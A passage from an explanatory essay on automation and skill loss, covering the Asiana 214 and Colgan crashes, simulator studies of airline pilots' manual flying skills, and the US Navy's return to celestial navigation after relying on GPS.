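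The crew started the approach too high and, as the pilots' website Code7700 describes it, made automation mistakes that took them higher still. The pilot flying selected a mode that made the aircraft begin to climb towards a preset height, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the power back to idle. With those settings, the autothrottle stopped controlling speed and left the power at idle. He expected it to add power when the speed fell to the target, but it did not, and for most of the last minute nobody else in the cockpit noticed. The speed dropped to just over 100 knots, against a target of 137. The crew tried to abandon the landing a few seconds before the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, and the Flight Safety Foundation counts 49 passengers and crew with serious injuries.

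The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) identifies the probable cause as the mismanaged descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and their delay in breaking off the approach. The first contributing factor it lists is the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014).

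Confusion about the automation's modes explains the Asiana crash better than poor handling skill does, and it was also the problem that had most worried the FAA's team in 1996. Still, a pilot used to setting his own power on a visual approach would probably have watched the speed out of habit, whatever he believed about the autothrottle. The NTSB largely agreed. Asiana's policy favoured full use of automation and did not encourage manual flight on ordinary trips, and the board thought that more hand flying of the 777 during training would probably have helped the pilot notice the falling speed and add power. It also named fatigue as a contributing factor, since the aircraft arrived at about half past three in the morning, Seoul time.

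The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, four of them to Asiana. One of the four was to allow more manual flight, both in training and on passenger flights. Neither the Colgan nor the Air France investigation had linked its accident so directly to everyday hand flying, although Asiana was by far the least deadly of the three accidents and the one in which the automation misled the crew most.

Investigators could not show in any of the three accidents that a pilot's once-good skills had faded. The Colgan captain had been weak from the start, the Air France copilots lacked training for the situation they met, and the Asiana pilot had too little practice at one kind of approach in an aircraft he barely knew. The accidents made a strong case for better training but were weaker evidence that autopilots had deskilled a generation of pilots. Testing that claim required putting pilots with known experience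 in a simulator, which researchers had begun to do by then.

### The Colgan families and the 2010 Act

Relatives of the people killed near Buffalo formed the Families of Continental Flight 3407, named after the airline on the tickets. They repeatedly went to Washington, attended hearings and pressed members of Congress for stricter rules on pilots' training, experience and rest.

A bill soon introduced in the House, H.R. 3371, would have directed the FAA to make airlines train their crews to recognise and recover from stalls and upsets (U.S. Congress). An upset is an unintended attitude or speed outside the normal range. In March 2010 the House folded the bill into a much larger FAA funding bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). The Senate had passed its own version, so the chambers had to reconcile the two bills, and the safety provisions were now tied to disputes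 about airport charges and air service to small towns.

The FAA's taxes and spending authority were due to expire in the summer of 2010 and needed another short extension, so House leaders attached the airline safety provisions to it. According to the Congressional Record, Representative Jerry Costello moved on 29 July to suspend the rules and pass the combined bill, a procedure used for measures with wide support. The bill became Public Law 111-216, the *Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010*, on 1 August.

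The best evidence of the families' influence comes from ARSA, the trade association of aircraft repair stations, which had no reason to flatter them. In *Safety Provisions Include Airline Mandates*, it complained that the Act imposed new burdens on airlines without the usual public consultation. It attributed the safety provisions to a "highly effective public lobbying campaign" by the families and noted that Congress had approved them unanimously.

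On training, Congress ordered the FAA to write rules under which airlines would

- teach crews, on the ground and in flight or a simulator, to recognise, avoid and recover from stalls and upsets;
- give remedial training to pilots with demonstrated weaknesses;
- provide mentoring and leadership training.

The Act also called for a panel of experts to study pilot training with stick pushers and in icing conditions. Most of these provisions closely follow the NTSB's findings on the Colgan crash. Other parts of the Act dealt with fatigue and a database of pilots' records that would let an airline see an applicant's failed tests.

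The best-known provision has a looser connection to the accident. It required every airline pilot, including first officers, to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, normally with at least 1,500 hours of flying. Previously a first officer could start with a commercial certificate and a few hundred hours. The rule would not have kept either Colgan pilot out of the cockpit, because the captain had 3,379 hours when he died and the first officer had mentioned during the flight that she had flown 1,600 hours around Phoenix. It would have kept Colgan from hiring the captain in 2005, when he reported 618 hours, but another 900 hours of the same kind of flying might not have corrected his weaknesses.

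Through the Act, Congress ordered restored teaching, in the sense used for celestial navigation, and for full stalls it ordered teaching that most airline pilots had never had. It did not require airlines to have their crews switch off the autopilot on ordinary flights. The FAA issued its rule on stall training in 2013, and its safety alert on everyday hand flying, from the same year, was voluntary. The NTSB had already concluded from the Colgan case that such alerts were ineffective because nobody had to check or record how airlines responded.

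### Why the warnings moved less than the deaths

The FAA's team more or less predicted what would happen to its report. It feared that the report would be shelved, and acknowledged that the FAA had difficulty making the industry pay for changes "when there is not a strong tie to an accident". It expected resistance over money, turf and liability, since an airline or manufacturer that fixes a safety problem may seem to admit that it had one. Learmount, who covered the report for *Flight International*, identified the same obstacle.

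Yet accidents had prompted the report, and the one at Nagoya killed five times as many people as the one near Buffalo, so the number of deaths cannot be the whole explanation. The Nagoya accident happened in Japan to a Taiwanese airline, so American legislators had few grieving constituents. The crew had also been fighting the autopilot, which was at least as much a reason to redesign the autopilot as to give pilots more practice.

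The team's 51 recommendations were also hard to campaign for. They covered cockpit design, certification, research, air traffic control and language, and only about three dealt directly with a pilot's own flying. Several merely asked the FAA to "encourage" something. The team also conceded, correctly, that highly automated airliners had a better safety record than the previous generation. A regulator could therefore accept the whole report without seeing an emergency. In January 1997 a British minister told Parliament that the Civil Aviation Authority was considering the recommendations (Hansard, 1997). In 2006 the FAA and industry groups began a study to update the report, and acknowledged progress in designing automation and training pilots to use it (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) carried out the study and delivered its 29 findings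 and 18 recommendations in September 2013, two months after the crash at San Francisco.

Regulators did not always act, even after a domestic accident with a famous victim. In 2002 a small chartered aircraft stalled and crashed at Eveleth, Minnesota, killing Senator Paul Wellstone and seven others. The next year the NTSB asked the FAA to consider requiring low-airspeed alerts. The FAA formed an internal team in 2006 and promised an update for 2007, but did not deliver it. The Q400 that crashed at Buffalo had no such alert to warn the crew before the stick shaker activated.

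Unlike these cases, the Colgan accident had persistent campaigners, specific findings that they could turn into demands, and a funding bill that Congress had to pass. Chance played a large part. The crew at Burlington made the same first mistake as the crew at Buffalo, in the same type of aircraft with the same misleading switch setting, but recovered in five seconds. If the Buffalo captain had also recovered, Colgan's training would have been just as poor, but there would have been no bereaved families to go to Washington.

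## What experiments found about pilots' lost skills, 2008 to 2016

Researchers in the United States and Europe tested for lost skill directly by putting working airline pilots in simulators, switching off the automation and measuring how well they performed. Most of the studies suggest that pilots get worse at hand flying when they rarely do it, but the findings differ on how much worse, and on whether hand flying is the skill most at risk.

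Most of the tests required pilots to fly on raw data, which means using only the basic instruments and working out each steering correction themselves. Airliners normally have a flight director, a set of guidance bars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer. A pilot who switches off the autopilot and follows the bars is hand flying, but a computer still calculates the corrections.

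### Gillen's grades and Ebbatson's recent flyers

Michael Gillen, a captain with a major American airline, finished one of the earlier studies in 2008 and described it in AeroSafety World's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010). He tested 30 pilots from American carriers during their regular refresher training. Each flew a takeoff, an engine failure at a speed too high to stop on the runway, a holding pattern, an instrument approach and a missed approach, in which the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. They flew without an autothrottle, flight director, map or prior briefing on the manoeuvres. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate.

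The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre. It ranged from 3.2 for the takeoff to 2.4 for the holding pattern, and the other three were about 3. A grade of 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and a 2 meant large ones that lasted more than ten seconds. The holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped course around a fixed point, probably demands the most of a pilot's sense of position, and crews almost never fly one on raw data.

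The pilots expected to do better. All 30 agreed, about half of them strongly, that they could fly the main manoeuvres on raw data, although 79 per cent thought their basic skills had declined. Four in five strongly agreed that they usually hand-flew below 10,000 feet, but Gillen points out that they may have done so with the flight director on.

His results are weaker evidence of decline than they look, because he had no earlier scores for these pilots and no better-practised group to compare them with. The captains must once have met the standard they now missed. But 13 of the 30 pilots were first officers, and some of them may never have met it, because an American first officer could then fly with a lower certificate.

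Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots who had recently done more hand flying handled an aircraft better, according to *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues. Hand flying in the few weeks before the test was more closely related to performance than the hours a pilot had flown over a whole career. This is a correlation, and pilots who handle an aircraft well may choose to hand-fly more often. Ebbatson expected a stronger effect among long-haul pilots and suggested testing them next.

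### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, started from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls well, but they had lost much of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of their position and recognise abnormal situations. Casner, a NASA research psychologist, wanted to know whether long use of automation had a similar effect on pilots who had never stopped working.

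His team recruited 16 paid volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for American carriers and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours with the researchers at a NASA simulator, flying arrivals, approaches and missed approaches at Memphis, where most of them had never flown. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out orders but gave no advice.

To test control skills, the team had the pilots fly programmed routes with different amounts of automation. It counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle reached the end of its scale. On the approach, the pilots made no errors in 128 assignments with the flight director on, and six in 128 on raw data. They did worse on the missed approach, where a lot happens quickly. On raw data they missed 12 of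 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. The paper's text reverses this last result, but the counts in its table are clear. Casner's team concluded that control skills were rusty but largely intact.

For the cognitive test, the researchers took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons, as airliners used to do. The pilots had to tune each beacon, select a course and notice for themselves when the next step was due. All 16 had learned this in basic training, but none still practised it.

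| Task without the flight management computer | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to assigned heights | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for a missed approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

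Only one pilot completed the flight without an error. Nearly all of them tuned the beacon and reached it, so they still knew how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four of them read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

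The researchers then switched off the automatic warnings and made the pilot's altimeter lag in one test and his heading indicator read wrong in another. Other instruments in the cockpit still read correctly. Nearly every pilot said something was wrong, but about a third did not visibly check the other instruments. Twelve of the 16 drifted off their assigned altitude, and only nine diagnosed the heading fault.

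In a third failure, similar to the one on Air France 447, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which the Colgan captain had failed to do, but only five added power. Half the pilots set off the warning no more than twice, and the other half set it off 4 to 13 times.

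Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner's team suspected that airlines rehearse the same few familiar faults. That would support Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies.

### Where the pilots' thoughts went

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else about the flight, or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 per cent when they hand-flew with the flight director, and 7 per cent when they flew on raw data. In the navigation test, the figure was 5 per cent when they had to navigate without the flight management computer.

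Pilots whose minds wandered more made no more errors of speed, height or course when they followed a programmed route. But they made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often during the airspeed failure (0.76). The first correlation means that differences in mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in navigation errors, but with only 16 pilots its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

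Casner and colleagues suggest that automation should free pilots to follow the progress of the flight, and that those who do may keep their navigation skills, while those who think about something else may lose them. Less careful pilots may also both daydream more and navigate worse, without one causing the other. The researchers recorded thoughts and errors in the same session, so they could not show that years of inattention had preceded the decline in skills.

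If this explanation is right, pilots could protect their skills by watching the automation more actively, without any hand flying. Casner's team proposed this but doubted that people could do it, because attention drifts from a system that seldom fails. Bainbridge had made much the same objection thirty years earlier.

### Long-haul and short-haul Airbus pilots

To study long-haul pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and colleagues in Germany had a European airline's rostering department pick pilots at random, reasoning that volunteers for such tests tend to be fairly skilled. Their first report compared two extremes, 27 long-haul captains on the Airbus A340 and 30 short-haul first officers on the smaller A320. They flew into Munich late at night in a full-motion simulator. After a missed approach, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to fly the second approach by hand on raw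 data.

On such an approach, radio beams show the pilot how far he is from the runway's centreline and the correct slope. The cockpit display marks the distance in dots, and licensing rules allow a deviation of one dot at most. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded that limit. Those numbers are small, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers'. However, the captains were on average twenty years older and flew a different aircraft. Their last two simulator sessions had also dealt more with command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying.

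Haslbeck and Hoermann dealt with the problem of age in *Flying the Needles* (2016) by adding short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. The study covers 126 pilots, apparently including most or all of the original 57. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar describe the four groups in *Stirring the Pot* (2018).

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings flown in the past 30 days |
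|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers (A320) | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers (A340) | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains (A320) | 30 | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains (A340) | 29 | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

The useful comparison is between the two middle rows. The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school longer ago, but they made about seven times as many landings. Accuracy varied mainly with fleet, and the long-haul pilots did worse. It would have varied mainly with rank if age or time since training mattered most. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicted fine control better than time since flight school or total hours.

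The 2018 paper reports deviations in the most demanding part of the approach, in cloud below 1,000 feet. The long-haul pilots were typically off by around 0.25 dots from the centreline and 0.3 to 0.4 dots from the glide slope. The short-haul pilots' deviations were about half as large.

Some of the difference could still come from the aircraft. The simulated A340 weighs over four times as much as the A320 and approaches the runway at 154 knots, compared with 137 for the A320. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, and a heavier aircraft may even be steadier in gusts, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that pilots may not fly them by hand in the same way. The long-haul pilots also moved the stick more, and more often in two directions at once, a habit known as stirring the pot. The researchers could not tell whether this came from lack of practice or from the aircraft. A better test would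 compare well-practised and poorly practised pilots on the same type of aircraft.

### Why the two studies disagree

Casner's team found control skills largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann reported erosion, probably mainly because they measured errors differently. On an approach, Casner's team counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, normally two dots from the centre. The long-haul Airbus pilots in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study typically stayed within half a dot, so most of them would have made no error by that standard. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured deviations continuously and compared these pilots with colleagues who flew more often, a comparison that Casner's study lacked. Both findings can be true, because a pilot can fly half as precisely as a colleague and still be safe.

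The amount of recent practice explains less. The 747-400 is mostly a long-haul aircraft, so Casner's pilots probably made few landings too, though his paper does not give the number. But they had flown more than a quarter of their hours, nearly 5,000 each on average, in aircraft without a flight management computer. That much early practice may have protected their control skills. Casner's team warned that the findings might not hold if future pilots got less basic training, because the skill has to be learned well first. The pilots were also volunteers, so they may have performed better than pilots in general would.

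Gillen compared 18 pilots of narrowbody aircraft with 12 who flew widebodies and made far fewer landings, and found no significant difference between the groups. He thought the widebody pilots' longer experience in older aircraft might have made up for their lack of recent practice. He could also have missed a gap as large as the one Haslbeck and Hoermann found, because his study had so few pilots and used a five-point scale.

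The claim that cognitive skills fade more than control skills is harder to settle. Haslbeck and Hoermann's study provides little evidence, because it did not test navigation separately and a radio beam showed the pilots where they should be. Casner's team tested both kinds of skill, but their pilots had kept up their control skills more. Airline pilots handle the controls on almost every takeoff and landing, and 11 of the 16 at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. None of the 16 practised navigating by beacon, so their navigation errors may reflect less practice as well as a skill that fades more easily.

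The gap was also narrower than it appears in the paper's summary. In total, the pilots made errors on 34 of 336 raw-data assignments, or 10 per cent, and on 27 of 160 navigation assignments, or 17 per cent. The navigation errors could be much larger, though. Missed altitudes in that test were off by an average of nearly 4,700 feet, compared with about 730 feet on the raw-data arrivals. The 1971 experiment is better evidence on whether cognitive skills fade more than manual ones, because its pilots gave up all flying for the same four months and still lost more of their cognitive skill. Together, the studies make it likely that cognitive skills are more at risk, but they do not show by how much.

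### What switching off the autopilot exercises

If cognitive skills are more at risk, then switching off the autopilot, the most obvious form of practice, may train the wrong skills. A pilot who does this in clear weather usually leaves the flight director and the map on. He practises moving the controls smoothly, but the computer still works out the route and what to do next, so he doesn't practise finding his position without the map or spotting a failed instrument. Only two of Casner's 16 pilots ever practised with the flight director off as well, and his team thought that following the flight director's bars was probably not enough even to keep instrument scanning sharp.

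This kind of hand flying still has some value. Results from Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's teams suggest that precise control depends on recent practice, and Casner's pilots daydreamed less when they hand-flew, even with the flight director on. With the autothrottle off, a pilot also has to watch the speed.

Crews could also practise the cognitive skills by sometimes turning off the flight director and the map, following the chart and working out the descent themselves. This is harder work and needs a day with little traffic. Casner's team thought that practice in flight or in regular training would help, and that computer-based simulators might also be effective. If the simulators work, airlines could maintain part of the skill quite cheaply, without a full-motion simulator or an aircraft.

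### From the simulator to accident rates

None of the four teams tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. The teams inferred the loss by comparing pilots with each other or with a fixed standard. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them more alert than on a normal flight.

None of the teams followed their pilots to see whether the less precise ones had more accidents. Such accidents are so rare that the study would need a very large number of pilots. Gillen mentions that one airline in his study had two instrument failures in ten years serious enough to leave crews flying on raw data, and that both crews landed safely.

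*Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025), a review that uses accident records, identified 73 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which airliner crews lost control in flight. In 41 of them, or 56 per cent, investigators cited poor manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. That category combines motor and cognitive failures, so the figure doesn't show which matters more. The data also leave out flights on which equally out-of-practice pilots had no trouble. Leonidov concedes that the effect of skill loss on accident rates is hard to isolate.

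The same review wrongly credits Casner's team with finding that cognitive flying skills decline by about 30 per cent over four months without practice, and uses the figure to help model how often pilots should train. Casner's team tested each pilot only once, and none had stopped flying. The trade publication Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* cites an industry survey and field observations as evidence that manual skills are degrading even among experienced instructors. However, pilots' opinions of their own flying are a poor substitute for tests, as the confidence of Gillen's pilots showed.

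The experiments also don't show how much practice is enough. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots who made about three landings a month with pilots who made about 16, but the comparison doesn't show where between those rates the loss of skill begins. In the FAA's *Recommendation 16-9* (2016), an advisory committee advised airlines against setting a monthly quota of hand-flying hours, because it knew of no evidence for any particular number.

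## How the Navy brought celestial navigation back, 2011 to 2026

The Navy restored celestial navigation with much less evidence than regulators had about hand flying. Nobody seems to have tested its officers without GPS, as researchers tested pilots without the autopilot. The officers who explained the decision did not cite any warship that had got lost because GPS failed. The Navy's leaders acted on a threat they expected, and they began with the few officers who would have to deal with it.

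### Who learned what

In 2011 the Navy resumed celestial training for the navigators and assistant navigators of its surface ships, according to Ocean Navigator. Most of the news coverage came in 2015, when the Naval Academy also resumed celestial training. Headlines about midshipmen sailing by the stars again gave the impression that the Academy had brought back the old course.

The Naval Academy had added only three hours of "celestial familiarization" to a third-year course on GPS, radar, tides and voyage planning. Midshipmen saw slides, did homework and took tests on the theory, but an Academy spokeswoman told Ocean Navigator that "they do not learn to use the sextant." Students at Kings Point, the merchant marine academy, spent more than three hours on celestial navigation in one week.

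Some midshipmen got a little further. Peter Hogan held a sextant for the first time in one of these classes, and told HeraldNet he could imagine spending a year learning to use it. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year went on summer cruises where, Arneson writes, they learned what a navigator does each day. During a race to Bermuda, the offshore sailing team navigated by the sky once its boats were 50 miles out.

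The Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, gave officers 26 hours of classroom work and sextant practice, compared with three hours at the Academy. The course covered every step from measuring time to plotting a fix, as well as the noon sight and using the sun to check a compass. Officers could finish it able to find a ship's position, which the Academy did not try to teach.

Three university ROTC units tried short courses like the Academy's. The Navy also planned advanced training with sextants for quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who plot the ship's position and help the navigator. Its training command expected to have that curriculum ready in 2016. A senior quartermaster interviewed in *Written in the Stars* (Lowe, 2020) says celestial navigation returned to the quartermasters' school in 2015. Two navigators, O'Donnell and Stanton Chlaupek, wrote in *Proceedings* in 2025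 that basic celestial topics returned for quartermasters and junior officers in 2017. The dates may refer to different courses, or one may be when the decision was made and the other when classes began.

The Navy needed outside help to rebuild its teaching. In 2016 four midshipmen from Kings Point, which had kept the skill, joined the destroyer USS *Benfold* for a passage from Yokosuka, Japan, to Guam. In *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, the ship's captain, Justin Harts, admitted that he was too rusty to teach the subject himself. He challenged the students to navigate with his quartermasters, without GPS or the ship's inertial system, which works out position by measuring the ship's own movements. They had a sextant, a watch, a pocket calculator and the usual books. The ship stayed within four miles of its planned track over the 1,341-mile passage.

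Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt astronomers help NROTC midshipmen learn celestial navigation* (2017) describes an online course meant to guide students through the tables of positions and corrections. Erika Grundstrom, who directed the university's astronomy labs, called the subject a bit of a lost art and said some of the materials were confusing.

The U.S. Naval Academy now seems to teach more celestial navigation than it did in 2015. Its May 2026 course list includes the subject in two courses, Navigation and Piloting and Advanced Navigation. Both cover STELLA, the Navy's program for turning sextant readings into a position, and students in Advanced Navigation use it in labs. The list gives no hours for celestial navigation and does not mention sextants. If midshipmen take their own sextant readings, the teaching is roughly what it was in 1998, when the Academy kept the sextant but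 used software for the arithmetic.

### Why the Navy changed its mind

Adm. Jonathan Greenert, then Chief of Naval Operations, the service's most senior officer, ordered the Navy to restore the teaching. The Navy also put celestial navigation into the manual of core competencies for new officers, which Arneson says will make the instruction "an enduring requirement". Instructors therefore can't drop it to free up hours for something else, but the Navy could still remove it from the core competencies, as it did in 2006.

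Officers gave several reasons for the return of celestial navigation and disagreed about whether cyberattacks were one of them. Lt. Cmdr. Ryan Rogers of the Academy said that the Navy had dropped celestial navigation because computers are great, but "there's no backup". The Washington Post's *After two decades, sailing by the stars is back at the Naval Academy* repeated his remark and attributed the return to the cyber threat. A Navy spokeswoman, Lt. Cmdr. Kate Meadows, told HeraldNet that fear of cyberattacks had not influenced the Academy's decision. In the same article, Lt. Alex Reardon, who was teaching the class, gave such attacks as one reason that students needed it. Arneson's announcement quotes the head of the Academy's cyber centre, who said that cyber warfare already affected every battlefield, but it lists electrical faults, worn equipment and satellite malfunctions as more likely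 causes of failure.

Reardon had been through one of those failures himself, when flooding in his ship's generators cut all its power. Some systems had batteries, but they would not have lasted indefinitely. He said it was "a little bit scary" to be in that position without being comfortable with celestial navigation. This is the closest these accounts come to an actual failure in which a sextant would have helped, and it involved neither an enemy nor the satellites.

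Brian Weeden, a former Air Force officer who studied space security, told Michigan Public that in a big war an enemy could shoot down the GPS satellites but would more likely jam or hack their signal. Jammers were already easy to buy online, and he thought Russia could probably jam even the signals reserved for the military.

In the open ocean, a sextant and paper tables are useful against all of these dangers, so the officers did not have to agree on which was most likely. Jamming alone would not immediately leave a warship without a position, because the inertial system needs no outside signal. However, that system's errors build up over time, so it cannot replace GPS permanently. Lowe reports that on the aircraft carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, celestial navigation was a contingency for losing both GPS and the inertial system. That is rarer than losing GPS, though a long power failure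 could cause it.

Rear Adm. Michael White, the head of Navy training, gave a reason that did not depend on electronic navigation failing. It had become easier to use and needed less training, and he wanted officers to understand the fundamentals. He compared officers who lacked this understanding to drivers who follow a car's navigation system without knowing north from south and end up in the wrong place.

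The 2013 grounding of the minesweeper USS *Guardian* supports him less than it seems to. The ship ran onto a reef in the Philippines that its digital chart showed in the wrong place. The crew relied exclusively on GPS fixes and did not heed lighthouses, according to a Navy report cited by HeraldNet. But GPS was working, so a perfect star sight would only have confirmed the ship's position without correcting the chart. Bearings on the lighthouses might have shown the crew their mistake. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, celestial navigation also teaches officers to think critically and allow for wind and current, which would help near land as well. That is plausible, but the article offers no test of it.

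The number of hours taught is probably better evidence of the Navy's motives than the interviews are. Three hours of theory is enough to introduce the fundamentals but not to give a ship a backup for GPS, so White's explanation fits the Academy. The 26-hour course makes sense only if the Navy thought a navigator might have to find the ship's position without GPS.

### The collisions of 2017

Two accidents in 2017 gave the Navy a more urgent reason to worry about basic seamanship. In June the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. In August another destroyer, the USS *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten. Both crews knew where they were, but they failed to keep clear of other ships in busy water. The *McCain*'s crew also lost track of which console controlled the steering.

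The *McCain*'s helmsman was having trouble steering and controlling speed at once, so the captain told him to pass the speed controls to a sailor at the next console. Using the consoles' touchscreens, the crew transferred the steering as well without realising it, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The crew then tried to slow down, but the throttles for the two propellers were no longer linked on the screen. The sailor slowed only the port propeller, and the ship swung to port across the tanker's path. After investigating the collision, the NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's oversight and training, and found that the touchscreens' design had made such errors more likely.

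In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on its destroyers, after crews strongly preferred them in surveys. With levers, a sailor can see and feel whether both engines are at the same setting. The Navy was reversing a choice of equipment more than undoing automation, because sailors set the speed themselves with either kind of control. The change was also easier to sustain than a return to the sextant, because a lever stays on the console after its advocates leave, while a navigator has to keep practising.

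The Navy also changed officers' training and career paths. Navy Times' *Surface warfare a running fix* (2018) describes plans to give department heads, the experienced officers who run a ship's main departments, revised tests with defined pass/fail standards. They would spend either 36 months in one ship or 18 months in each of two, and would no longer fill staff jobs at sea in their second tour.

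In November 2018, Vice Adm. Rich Brown, the commander of the surface force, approved a limit on how long officers can go without standing watch, to meet the requirements of the Navy's review of the accidents. According to the U.S. Navy's *CNSF Signs New Surface Warfare Watchstander Proficiency Requirements Instruction* (2018), an officer of the deck, who runs the bridge on the captain's behalf, must stand a watch at least once every 45 days. For officers in charge of the engines or combat systems, the limit is 30 days. Anyone who goes longer has to take a refresher to requalify.

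The FAA's advisers had refused to set a monthly quota for hand flying because nobody knew the right number. The Navy probably didn't know the right number for its own rule either, but 17 sailors had died, and a rough limit may well be better than none. The main weakness of the limit is that it measures time on watch rather than skill. The announcement does not mention celestial navigation, and an officer could presumably stay qualified for years while using an electronic chart on every watch.

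### USS *Essex* crosses the Pacific

In February 2022, Lt. Cmdr. Caroline Stanton, the navigator of the amphibious assault ship USS *Essex*, guided the ship from Hawaii to the waters off San Diego by the sun, moon, planets and stars. She wanted to find out whether a modern warship could make a whole ocean passage without its electronics. She and Walter O'Donnell, the Newport instructor who sailed with her, later described the passage in *Proceedings*, where her name appears as Stanton Chlaupek.

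The *Essex* is 847 feet long and displaces about 45,000 tons. Stanton needed the consent of the captain, Kelly Fletcher, who would have taken the blame if the ship had got into trouble. In the U.S. Navy's account, Stanton says most captains would have let her take sights but insisted that the bridge officers keep steering by their electronic charts.

Preparation took most of the deployment. Stanton taught junior officers and quartermasters the theory, then had them practise with sextants on deck. On the way out from San Diego to Guam, and again from Japan to Hawaii, they kept a paper plot of the ship's position and compared it with GPS, so they could see their mistakes before they switched the displays off.

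For the final passage, O'Donnell and Stanton Chlaupek ruled out GPS, the electronic charts and STELLA. They worked out every sight by hand, which took three to four hours a day, and spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge. The officers on watch kept one paper plot and the quartermasters kept another, so that the two could be checked against each other.

Two sets of electronics stayed on for safety. A quartermaster logged the ship's GPS position in the chart room, as Navy rules require, but did not share it with the navigators. In the combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks other ships and aircraft, sailors monitored the ship's position by GPS and were to intervene if it strayed 10 nautical miles from its track.

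The long waits between fixes were the hardest part. A navigator needs to see both the star and the horizon, so star sights are possible only around dawn and dusk. The ship routinely went 12 hours at night without a fix, and cloud twice stretched the gap beyond 15 hours. Between fixes, the crew used dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its course, speed and time since the last fix. Steering one degree off course for 12 hours at 16 knots puts a ship more than three miles off track. After an evening fix, the navigators chose a small correction for the current and usually waited until morning to learn whether it had worked.

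On the first day the ship drifted five miles off track. After that it stayed within two miles, and near San Diego the crew were consistently plotting positions within a mile of the track. These figures measure how closely the ship followed its planned route, so they depend on steering and current as well as the accuracy of the sights. They are easily good enough for a ship in mid-ocean.

Accounts differ on how long the trip from Honolulu to San Diego took. O'Donnell and Stanton Chlaupek say five days and the U.S. Navy says six, but both give the distance as more than 1,800 nautical miles. At 15 knots, a ship would cover 1,800 nautical miles in five days, but the shortest route is about 2,270 nautical miles, which would take a little over six. The crew may have navigated without electronics for five days of a six-day crossing, though neither account includes this explanation.

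The passage proved that a crew could do this, but the crew was far from typical, with an enthusiastic navigator, a specialist teacher, a willing captain and months of practice. The Lowe article about the *Eisenhower* gives a better idea of ordinary standards. Daisy Nunezlopez, a junior quartermaster on that ship, was 40 miles out with her first fix and later got within 10. A fix within 10 miles would be useful in an emergency, but if the *Essex* had been 10 miles off its track, the sailors watching GPS would have stepped in.

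A few other ships have made similar passages. The destroyer USS *Porter* crossed the Atlantic this way in June 2023, after its navigator and senior quartermaster expressed interest. *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)*, from the American military's media service, DVIDS, describes a minesweeper whose bridge team navigated by the sky while the combat information centre tracked the ship on GPS. These bridge teams stopped navigating by GPS for a time, which is the furthest degree of reversal, but they did so because individual officers wanted to, and each ship returned to GPS afterwards.

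### Orders and daily practice

Since 2015, the surface fleet's navigation manual has required ships to practise daily by completing a celestial "day's work", which typically includes morning sun sights, a latitude at noon, compass checks and star fixes at dawn and dusk. In 2020, the quartermasters on the *Eisenhower* practised every day, and their senior chief made them do some of the calculations by hand so that they would not depend entirely on STELLA.

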